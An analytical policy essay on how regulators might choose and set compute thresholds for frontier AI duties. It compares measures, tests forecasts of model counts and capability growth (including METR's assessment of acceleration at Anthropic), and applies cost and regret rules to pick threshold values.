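A regulator can apply extra duties only to models that exceed both of two thresholds, or to any model that exceeds at least one. Suppose each threshold identifies 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly includes 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both catches 64 percent of the dangerous models and includes 1 percent of the harmless ones. Requiring only one catches 96 percent of the dangerous models but includes 19 percent of the harmless ones.

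California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers that pass both the compute and the revenue threshold. This keeps the number of companies small, but in California a developer with less revenue can train an equally powerful model without writing a risk framework. The EU comes closer to accepting either compute or another measure, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU AI Act lists parameters, data and other criteria for the Commission to consider.

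Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers, to catch the most widely used. These pairings make more sense than compute with spending, because they combine different kinds of evidence. Spending tends to be wrong about the same models as compute, so it adds little.

### The price of avoiding theory

The table compares the six measures. The last column lists what a regulator has to assume to treat each measure as a sign of danger. Anyone who fixes a threshold years in advance must also assume some version of claim 5, whichever measure they choose.

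| Measure | When it is known | Who can check it | Size of the error | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Shortly before training | The developer, and partly its cloud company | Factor of 1.4 between methods; larger for outsiders | Claim 1, some link from compute to capability, and a weak form of claim 4 |
| Capability index | After training | Anyone with access to the model | About 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro | General ability goes with dangerous ability |
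| Time horizon | Weeks after testers get access | METR, since most tasks are private | Often a factor of 2 either way; unreliable above 16 hours | Skill at long software tasks goes with dangerous ability |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | After training | Experts with access to the model | Large unless many people take part | Claim 4, for the harm tested |
| Number of users | After release | The developer; nobody, for downloaded models | Small for accounts, unknown for downloads | Harm grows with reach |
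| Revenue | Once a year | Auditors | Small | Dangerous models come from companies with large sales |

Revenue and user numbers depend least on the disputed theory, because neither requires a view about scaling. But a regulator that relied on them alone would examine popular and high-revenue models whether or not they could do serious harm. It could also miss a dangerous model from a small laboratory until somebody used it. These measures are better for deciding which companies can afford to comply with a duty than for identifying dangerous models.

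Tests for dangerous abilities are the best choice for a regulator that rejects the theory behind the forecasts but still wants to find dangerous models. A regulator that relied only on these tests would lose the early warning it could get from estimating compute before training, and would need enough staff to test every model that could plausibly be dangerous. No authority has that many evaluators, so regulators also need a measure that is easier to apply to choose which models to test first.

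Regulators can use compute to sort models, because sorting requires only a correlation between compute and dangerous abilities. They can check that correlation by recording which models above and below the threshold turn out to have those abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises legislators to make it possible to replace the measure as well as the threshold's value. If the record shows many more models like DeepSeek-V3 below the threshold, regulators will need the power to replace the measure.

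## Testing whether the forecast is accurate enough

A regulator who has chosen compute as a measure will usually also rely on forecasts of how many models will pass the threshold, how capable those models will be, or how long the threshold will keep capturing the right ones. How accurate these forecasts must be depends on the decision, because a forecast can be wrong in several ways and usually only one or two of them matter to a given decision.

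### Three kinds of error

Measurement error is the gap between a model's true compute or capability and the figure the regulator has for it. Sorting error occurs when a threshold leaves out a dangerous model or includes a harmless one. Forecasting error is the gap between the predicted trend and the actual one.

These tests are mostly separate, though people often treat a poor result on any one of them as discrediting the whole forecast. The 30 percent error that the European Commission allows in reported compute could move a model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold if it is close to it, but not if it was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. And measuring compute exactly wouldn't make the threshold sort models correctly by capability, since DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below it and the weaker Llama 3.1 405B above it.

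A forecast of how many models will exceed a threshold can be right even when the models are measured and sorted poorly, because a model wrongly placed above the threshold cancels out one wrongly placed below it. An agency needs only the total to decide how many evaluators to hire. Before fining a particular company, though, it needs an accurate figure for that company, which the total doesn't provide.

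### A test in six steps

Since the same forecast can pass for one purpose and fail for another, a regulator has to test it against a particular decision. A reasonable procedure is:

1. State the decision, and say which error could change it. "How many evaluators should we hire for 2027?" is a decision. "Is the forecast any good?" is not.
2. Fix the tolerable error before looking at the results. A staffing plan might survive a count that is wrong by a factor of two.
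3. Hold back recent data. Fit the forecast to the older records, then see how well it predicts the newer ones.
4. Compare it with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that next year will add as many models as last year did.
5. Check the stated ranges. Ranges that a forecaster calls 90 percent should contain about nine outcomes in ten.
6. Repeat the exercise with rival models and see whether the decision changes.

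Setting the error tolerance after testing the forecast defeats its purpose, because an official who likes a threshold can then call any errors acceptable. The right tolerance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Checking whether a forecaster's ranges are accurate takes more outcomes than a regulator is likely to have. Over ten outcomes, a forecaster whose 90 percent ranges really do contain 90 percent of outcomes still has about a 7 percent chance of missing three or more. One whose ranges contain only 70 percent has a 38 percent chance of missing two or fewer, and so of seeming accurate. Bank supervisors had this difficulty with 250 results a year, and forecasters of AI often have fewer than ten.

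A forecaster can also pass by giving ranges so wide that nothing falls outside them. Statisticians discourage this with an interval score, which for a 90 percent range is

score = (U − L) + 20 × M

where U and L are the upper and lower ends of the range, and M is the distance by which the outcome missed it, or zero if the outcome fell inside. Lower scores are better. A range of 51 to 119 scores 68 if it contains the outcome. A bolder range of 60 to 90 scores 30 if the outcome is 80, but 130 if the outcome is 95.

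### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90 percent range 45 to 148).

They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which admits a model if, for example, researchers have cited it over 1,000 times or its training cost more than $1 million. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and then simulated each later year as follows:

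1. Total computing for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year.
2. Developers spend 40 percent of it on training models that they release, falling to 30 percent from 2027. The rest goes on running models, experiments and other uses.
3. The year's largest model takes between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute.
4. The simulation divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in the past, and draws models at random until it has used up each share.

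Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as their range.

The rise in the count can be explained without a scaling law. In the historical data, each tenfold band of model sizes received roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band contains about the same number of models. Near the top, that number is about 15 a year (Kumar and Manning's median for models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14 to 16, with a range of 6 to 35). If the largest model grows by a factor of four each year, it moves up about 0.6 of a tenfold band, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by roughly nine each year. Kumar and Manning's medians are close to this, with 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. The cumulative count accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential.

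Suppose the European Commission is deciding how many evaluators to hire and can tolerate a count that is wrong by a factor of two. Judged by its own ranges, Kumar and Manning's forecast is accurate enough even for 2028, when the range runs from 103 (0.6 times the median) to 306 (1.9 times the median). But it is still an open question whether those ranges can be trusted.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its predicted range. This is weak evidence, because they had already used those years to fit the method. Some ranges were also wide. For 2023 they predicted 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the database contained 54. The end of 2024 is a better test, because they left that year out of the fit. The simulation gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had given the simulation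 the recorded size of that year's largest model.

The forecast for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models, with a median of 45. Epoch AI had counted 30 by April and 33 by June. At that rate, the count would reach about 42 by December, close to the median.

The forecast for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 77) and 12 to 38 above 10^26 (median 24). Epoch AI's count for 2026 will take some months to become a fair test, because models are added to the database late. Kumar and Manning didn't fit their method to 2024 for the same reason. Many of the compute totals are also outsiders' estimates, which Anthropic says have generally been too high for its models. The count of models above 10^26 may therefore be wrong, and an error in the count can be mistaken for an error in the forecast or can hide one.

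Even a perfect forecast of the 2026 count would not show that the simulation was worth running, because a crude baseline might predict the count just as well. Kumar and Manning report 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. Starting from those numbers, one baseline adds 20 models every year and another doubles the total every year.

| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
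|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 models a year | 44 | 64 | 104 |
| Kumar and Manning's median | 45 | 77 | 165 |
| Double every year | 48 | 96 | 384 |
| Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range | 32–64 | 51–119 | 103–306 |

All three forecasts are nearly the same for 2025 and fall inside the range for 2026. They don't clearly differ until 2028, long after the Commission has to decide whom to hire.

The growth rate looks like the weakest assumption. Kumar and Manning got 4.1x a year by averaging a historical rate of 6.3x and a forecast of 3.4x based on chip supply and spending, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They admit that this weighting is subjective. Over four years, total compute would grow 134-fold at 3.4x a year and 1,575-fold at 6.3x. Their simulation varies the rate with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it almost never includes rates near the historical 6.3x.

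A twelvefold difference in compute is about one tenfold band, and a band holds about 15 models a year, so moving from the lower rate to the higher one would add only about 40 models to the total by the end of 2028. The largest model's share of training compute probably matters more. If it uses half of the total, at most two developers can train at that scale, whereas at 5 percent there is room for twenty.

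The number of models a regulator will have to examine will also differ from the number above the line. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate models offered only elsewhere, such as in China, and that its rules may not cover image and video generators. Companies that modify someone else's model may come under the rules, though. With a margin for these uncertainties, the forecast is accurate enough to plan staffing a year or two ahead.

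### How forecasts of capability have done

Forecasts of what models can do have a worse record than this forecast of how many models there will be. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of capability forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours and joined a panel of AI forecasters in August 2025.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
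|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
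| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | The scenario *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026, by Todd's count |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme when it appeared, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

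The errors ran in both directions. Todd expected $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. The same people could be badly wrong about test scores and right about the economy, so a good record on one gives a regulator little reason to trust forecasts of the other.

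The seven failures in the table should not be treated as independent. Todd chose the questions, and most of them concern abilities or sales that rose together. A single change of pace could have produced nearly all the errors, and Todd thinks it largely did. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. He also thinks he misread percentages. On a steadily doubling trend, a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes the same time as a rise from 2 to 4, but it is tempting to expect 10 to rise only to 12.

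This suggests that any expert forecast should have to beat a simple baseline, which assumes that the most recent trend continues. That baseline would have been more accurate than most of the experts over these 18 months, but not in a period when progress slowed, and a regulator has no such period to test it on.

The errors were mostly in timing, which is what matters when a government fixes a threshold in advance. In August 2025 Todd expected models to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, but they had nearly reached that score 13 months later. A five-year rule that relied on his forecast would have been out of date in its second year.

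### METR's study of progress at Anthropic

METR tried to measure directly whether progress had sped up again in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

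METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. To look for a change of pace, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores, one for the earlier period and one for the later, as the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. The acceleration is then

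slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line

METR estimated that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

METR then varied its method, roughly as the sixth step of the test requires. Across other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI took similar precautions with public data in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It prepared the scores in four ways, for example by keeping only models that beat every earlier release,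 or only the main numbered releases of three leading companies.

The result also depends on data that outsiders don't have. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own document for its model Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because METR added models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. An agency that relies on public data may therefore learn of a change of pace months after the developer does.

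Lewis's objection that an index's points may not represent equal gains applies here. Suppose a score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. If each point above 110 represents half as much ability as each point below it, ability grew by the same amount in both years, even though the score rose twice as fast in the second.

METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It may be overstating the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It may be understating the acceleration because some growth rates had risen again very recently, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

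Readers can't settle this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it to a regulator in confidence. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

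The episode also shows that measurement error can make it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI's effect on its own research, which Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Given the uncertainty in METR's other estimates, nobody could tell which side of 2 the company was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those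 models was low, so Anthropic could have mismeasured the speedup and still judged the risk correctly.

### Extending a trend without knowing its cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so someone who had forecast Anthropic's compute perfectly would still have missed it. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's.

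There are other explanations for the acceleration in public data. Naam thinks much of it came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

These explanations fit the past year about equally well but imply different futures. If the speed-up came from catching up or a burst of spending, progress may return to its old rate. If AI gives researchers a fixed amount of help, progress should stay at about double that rate. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress should keep accelerating. The table shows how much progress each case would bring, counted in years at the old rate. The last row assumes that the pace starts at double the old rate and doubles again every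 year, which gives 2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2 years' worth of progress after T years.

| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns to the old rate | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| It doubles every year from there | 1.2 | 2.9 | 20 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The assumption that the current pace will continue leads to little error over six months unless progress slows. By the third year, the highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, and the trend itself gives no reason to prefer one to another. METR saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data would slow progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times during the study.

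*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year, but newer data suggested growth of about ten times a year. The two rates differ by a factor of about three over one year. Over three years, the difference compounds to about thirty, with growth of 35 times at the older rate and 1,000 times at the newer one.

Very recent data can mislead even more. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump in capability score between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came two months apart, into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. At that pace the horizon would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, but two months is too short a period to support any annual rate.

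Naam's main complaint is that these trends describe performance on benchmarks, not on real work. The usual conversion assumes that every five points on Epoch AI's index double the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. By that conversion, the best models should manage tasks of many hours. For real tasks inside the companies, Naam puts the length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine at Google. The extrapolated lengths are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A tenfold gap might be expected, because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be much faster. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

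How much this should reassure a regulator depends on the type of harm. Unlike benchmarks, research inside a company involves many vague goals. Breaking into a computer network is more like a benchmark, since the attacker usually finds out quickly whether it worked. A trend in benchmark scores could therefore overstate AI's usefulness to researchers and still be a fair guide to its usefulness to hackers.

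A causal explanation doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. *METR Time Horizons* includes a prediction that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The theory is sensible, but METR's evidence from Anthropic, on a different measure, so far suggests the opposite. Regulators can still test it. If reinforcement learning's share of spending rises and progress doesn't slow, that would be evidence against the theory.

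### How much accuracy each duty requires

A forecast can be quite inaccurate and still support a light reporting duty, such as notifying an agency and filing a short description of a model. The difference of about 1.4 between two ways of estimating compute is tolerable when the worst result is an unnecessary form. Sorting models has to work better than choosing at random, and a count of future models within a factor of two is enough to plan the work. Kumar and Manning's forecast probably meets that standard for one or two years. Its range for 2028 may also be right, but agencies don't need to commit to 2028 staffing now.

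A costly duty, such as an outside audit or expensive security measures, requires direct evidence that the threshold separates dangerous models from others well. Suppose a regulator tests 30 models above the line and a random 30 below it, and finds a dangerous ability in 12 of the first group and 3 of the second. The rates are 40 and 10 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 51 percentage points. So 60 tests can show that the threshold helps, though not by how much. They are much less useful for estimating how many dangerous models the threshold misses. If there are 200 models below the line, the 3 positive results are compatible with anything from about 4 to 53 dangerous ones among them. Companies close to the line also need a way to correct their figures, because a measurement error of 30 percent can determine whether the duty applies to them.

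Regulators should require that evidence to come from recent models, and about a year seems the longest they can rely on it without testing again. At twice the old pace, models change as much in one year as they used to in two, or in three at METR's upper figure of three times the old pace.

Prohibiting the training of a model requires a forecast of what it could do if it were built. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years away at the old rate of progress. It would arrive in about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, 12 months at twice the rate, and 8 months at three times. These dates assume that the pace stays constant and that we know how far away the ability is, and past capability forecasts give little reason for confidence about that distance. The government would also need to know that the cap would stop the ability from appearing, but METR found an acceleration in capabilities that did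 not come from faster growth in training compute.

No forecast described here is accurate enough to justify a ban lasting several years. Such a forecast could support a pause of perhaps six months, which a government would renew only on new evidence. A longer ban would have to be justified mainly by the severity of the possible harm.

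## Setting the number

Two officials could agree on every fact about AI and still want different thresholds, because the right number also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a forecaster knew exactly how likely a model was to be dangerous at every level of training compute, and the chance at 3 × 10^25 FLOP was 12 percent. A regulator couldn't decide from that alone whether to examine a model trained with that much compute. An official who mainly fears a biological attack would probably examine it, while one who mainly fears driving small laboratories out of business might not.

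### How sure a regulator has to be

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. A drug company should have much stronger evidence that its product doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than a factory needs to accept a batch of belt buckles.

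Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. One reply is that they could report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 12 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 12 percent, and so has still made an ethical judgement. Jeffrey (1956) defended the reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities and neither accept nor reject hypotheses, because how bad a mistake would be depends on what people do with the hypothesis. The same evidence about a batch of polio vaccine might justify inoculating monkeys but not children, so nobody can judge how bad a mistake would be without knowing how the vaccine will be used.

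Jeffrey's division of labour suits compute thresholds quite well. Forecasters estimate the chance of danger, and legislators decide what the threshold is for and weigh the downsides. The same forecast can then support a low threshold for a reporting duty and a much higher one for a ban.

The division isn't clean, though. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive risk and values in science* that scientists have to consider the consequences of errors while they are still producing the evidence. In studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours before anyone could calculate a cancer rate.

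*Inductive Risk and Regulatory Toxicology* (Hicks 2017) describes a disagreement over how to count borderline test results. US government scientists tested a fast screening method on 55 chemicals known to act like oestrogen. The method clearly detected 38, missed 6, and gave the other 11 low scores that could count either way. The scientists counted those 11 as detected, which made the miss rate 6 out of 55, or 10.9 percent. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counted them as missed and got 17 out of 55, or 30.9 percent. More precise scores wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the two sides differed over how weak an effect has to be before a regulator can ignore it.

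Before AI forecasters can fit any curve, they have to decide whether a model that helps novices through some steps of making a weapon but not others counts as dangerous or harmless. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid such judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A regulator should therefore define a dangerous model before asking anyone for a probability.

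### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and N the cost of needlessly including a harmless one. If the regulator covers the model, there is a chance of 1 − p that it does so needlessly, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × N. If it leaves the model out, the expected cost is p × M. Covering the model is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

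which rearranges to

p > N / (N + M)

The right-hand side is the cut-off, p*. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as needlessly covering a safe one, p* is 1/10, and the regulator should cover any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. If a treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, it is worth giving once the chance of disease passes 10 percent.

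M includes only the harm that covering the model would prevent. If developers file a form that nobody reads, M is zero and the regulator shouldn't require the form from anyone. N includes the regulator's time as well as the developer's. If an agency can evaluate 20 models a year and 40 are above its threshold, each harmless model it examines takes the place of one that might be dangerous. N therefore rises as the threshold falls and the queue gets longer.

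Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly for this reason. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would rather officials focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

### Two theories that sometimes agree

The cost rule requires a probability, and rival theories imply different probabilities. The two theories below are invented, and no evidence supports either. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute in FLOP, so x = 25 means 10^25 FLOP. Let logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0.

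Theory A: p = logistic(2(x − 26.5))

Theory B: p = logistic(x − 27.5)

On theory A, danger appears fairly quickly around 10^26.5 FLOP. On theory B it builds up more slowly and reaches even odds ten times later. Setting p equal to p* and solving for x gives the best threshold under each:

Theory A: x = 26.5 − ½ ln(M / N)

Theory B: x = 27.5 − ln(M / N)

| Cost of a miss, in needless inclusions | p* | Threshold under A | Threshold under B |
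|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10^26.5 | 10^27.5 |
| 7.4 | 0.12 | 10^25.5 | 10^25.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 10^24.2 | 10^22.9 |

A regulator who thinks a miss is about 7.4 times as bad as a needless inclusion can set the threshold at 10^25.5 without deciding which theory is right. The thresholds implied by the two theories stay within a factor of two of each other as long as a miss is between about 4 and 13 times as bad as a needless inclusion. Outside that range, the regulator has to consider the theory, because the thresholds differ by a factor of ten at a ratio of 1 and a factor of twenty at a ratio of 99.

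Which theory implies the lower threshold also depends on how much the regulator wants to avoid missing dangerous models. A model needs more compute under B than under A to reach even odds of being dangerous, but small models are more likely to be dangerous under B. A regulator who badly wants to avoid misses therefore needs a lower threshold under B.

A regulator can therefore set the theory aside only where rival theories lead to similar numbers. It has to check this using the costs it actually believes in, because adjusting the costs until the theories agree amounts to choosing the answer first. It also has to include the theories its serious critics hold. Suppose a critic thinks compute has nothing to do with danger and that every model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If the critic is right, the regulator should cover no models at a p* of 0.12 and all models at 0.01, so no compute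 threshold is right. The regulator could answer this critic with tests showing that models above a threshold are dangerous more often than models below it, but not by pointing out that A and B agree.

### What to do when the theories disagree

One option is to choose the threshold with the smallest regret, meaning how much worse a threshold does than the best one for whichever theory turns out to be true. The table gives regret in needless inclusions per year, assuming developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold band of compute, roughly the number Kumar and Manning found near the top.

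| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26.5 (best under A) | 0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10^26.92 (compromise) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10^27.5 (best under B) | 6.5 | 0 |
| 99 | 10^22.9 (best under B) | 12.5 | 0 |
| 99 | 10^23.57 (compromise) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 99 | 10^24.2 (best under A) | 0 | 19.9 |

If one miss is as bad as 99 needless inclusions, following theory A when it is false does as much harm each year as about 20 needless inclusions. The compromise does as much harm as about 4 a year, whichever theory is true.

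This method is a less pessimistic version of statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case *loss*. Jeffrey calls Wald's criterion "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because anyone using it acts as if the least favourable hypothesis were the likely one. Regret excludes unavoidable losses, so it doesn't give a theory extra weight merely because the theory predicts bad outcomes.

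Minimising regret doesn't require assigning probabilities to the theories, but the result depends on which theories are on the list. Adding one that puts the danger at 10^20 FLOP will lower the compromise, even if that theory is implausible. A regulator should therefore publish its list and require some evidence for each entry. A regulator willing to give A and B even odds can instead average their probabilities and apply the cost rule, which gives thresholds of 10^26.8 and 10^23.5 for the two cost ratios in the table. These are so close to the compromises that the choice of method makes little difference here.

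A regulator can also lighten the duty. Suppose the duty is an expensive audit, and a needless audit is as bad as a miss, so that the two theories lead to thresholds ten times apart. If the regulator replaces the audit with a screening test that costs a seventh as much and prevents nearly as much harm, p* falls to about 0.12 and the theories give the same threshold. Where a miss is already as bad as 99 needless inclusions, a cheaper duty moves the thresholds further apart, unless it also prevents much less harm.

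The most useful option is probably for the regulator to add a second test in the range where its theories disagree. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out a similar rule for doctors, with two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only in between.

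Suppose a test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and that p* is 0.5. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP has a 73 percent chance of being dangerous under theory A and a 38 percent chance under theory B, so the theories lead to opposite decisions. A positive result raises these chances to 96 and 85 percent, and a negative one lowers them to 23 and 6 percent, so both theories lead to the same decision after either result. The same is true of every other model between 10^26.5 and 10^27.5 FLOP, and testing all the models in this range would take about 15 tests a year. With a p* of 0.01, the theories agree after the test on all but the smallest of the disputed models.

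Restricting the test to disputed models also keeps the cost down. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that start-ups could least afford mandatory testing of every new model. The American government may soon have such a test. According to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the executive order of June 2026 provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, although the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

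### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

As far as the public record shows, nobody calculated the European or the American threshold in this way. The European Commission says the 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think legislators "likely" chose it to match the leading models at the time of drafting, and say it is unclear where the best threshold would be. Estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) fit this account. They put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude 2, from the same year, at 3.9 × 10^24.

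The European legislators seem to have chosen which models to cover and then found a number that covered them. That is reasonable for a law that defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But it leaves out how likely those models were to be dangerous and the burden of regulating harmless ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected that burden to be larger than legislators realised, and predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it anticipated. He pointed out that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, whereas very few had spent $100 million.

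The American threshold was meant for models that didn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler note that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the number arbitrary, as does *Data-Centric AI Governance*. State senator Scott Wiener used the same number in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. He justified it, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, by saying that it excludes many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm".

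Wiener supplies part of what the cost rule needs, a low estimate of p for existing models based on tests, but doesn't weigh the two kinds of mistake. The tests show that testers hadn't found danger in the models released by then, the largest of which had used perhaps half as much compute as the 10^26 threshold, but they don't show that danger begins at that threshold.

Biden's order had a second threshold that fits the cost rule better. According to Heim and Koessler, developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. A lower number makes sense if such models are more likely to be dangerous at a given size, or if missing a dangerous one would do more harm. Heim and Koessler weren't sure the number was right, because researchers have little evidence about scaling in biology and the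 requirement could cover many developers. Specialised biological tools need only about a hundredth of the compute that general models do.

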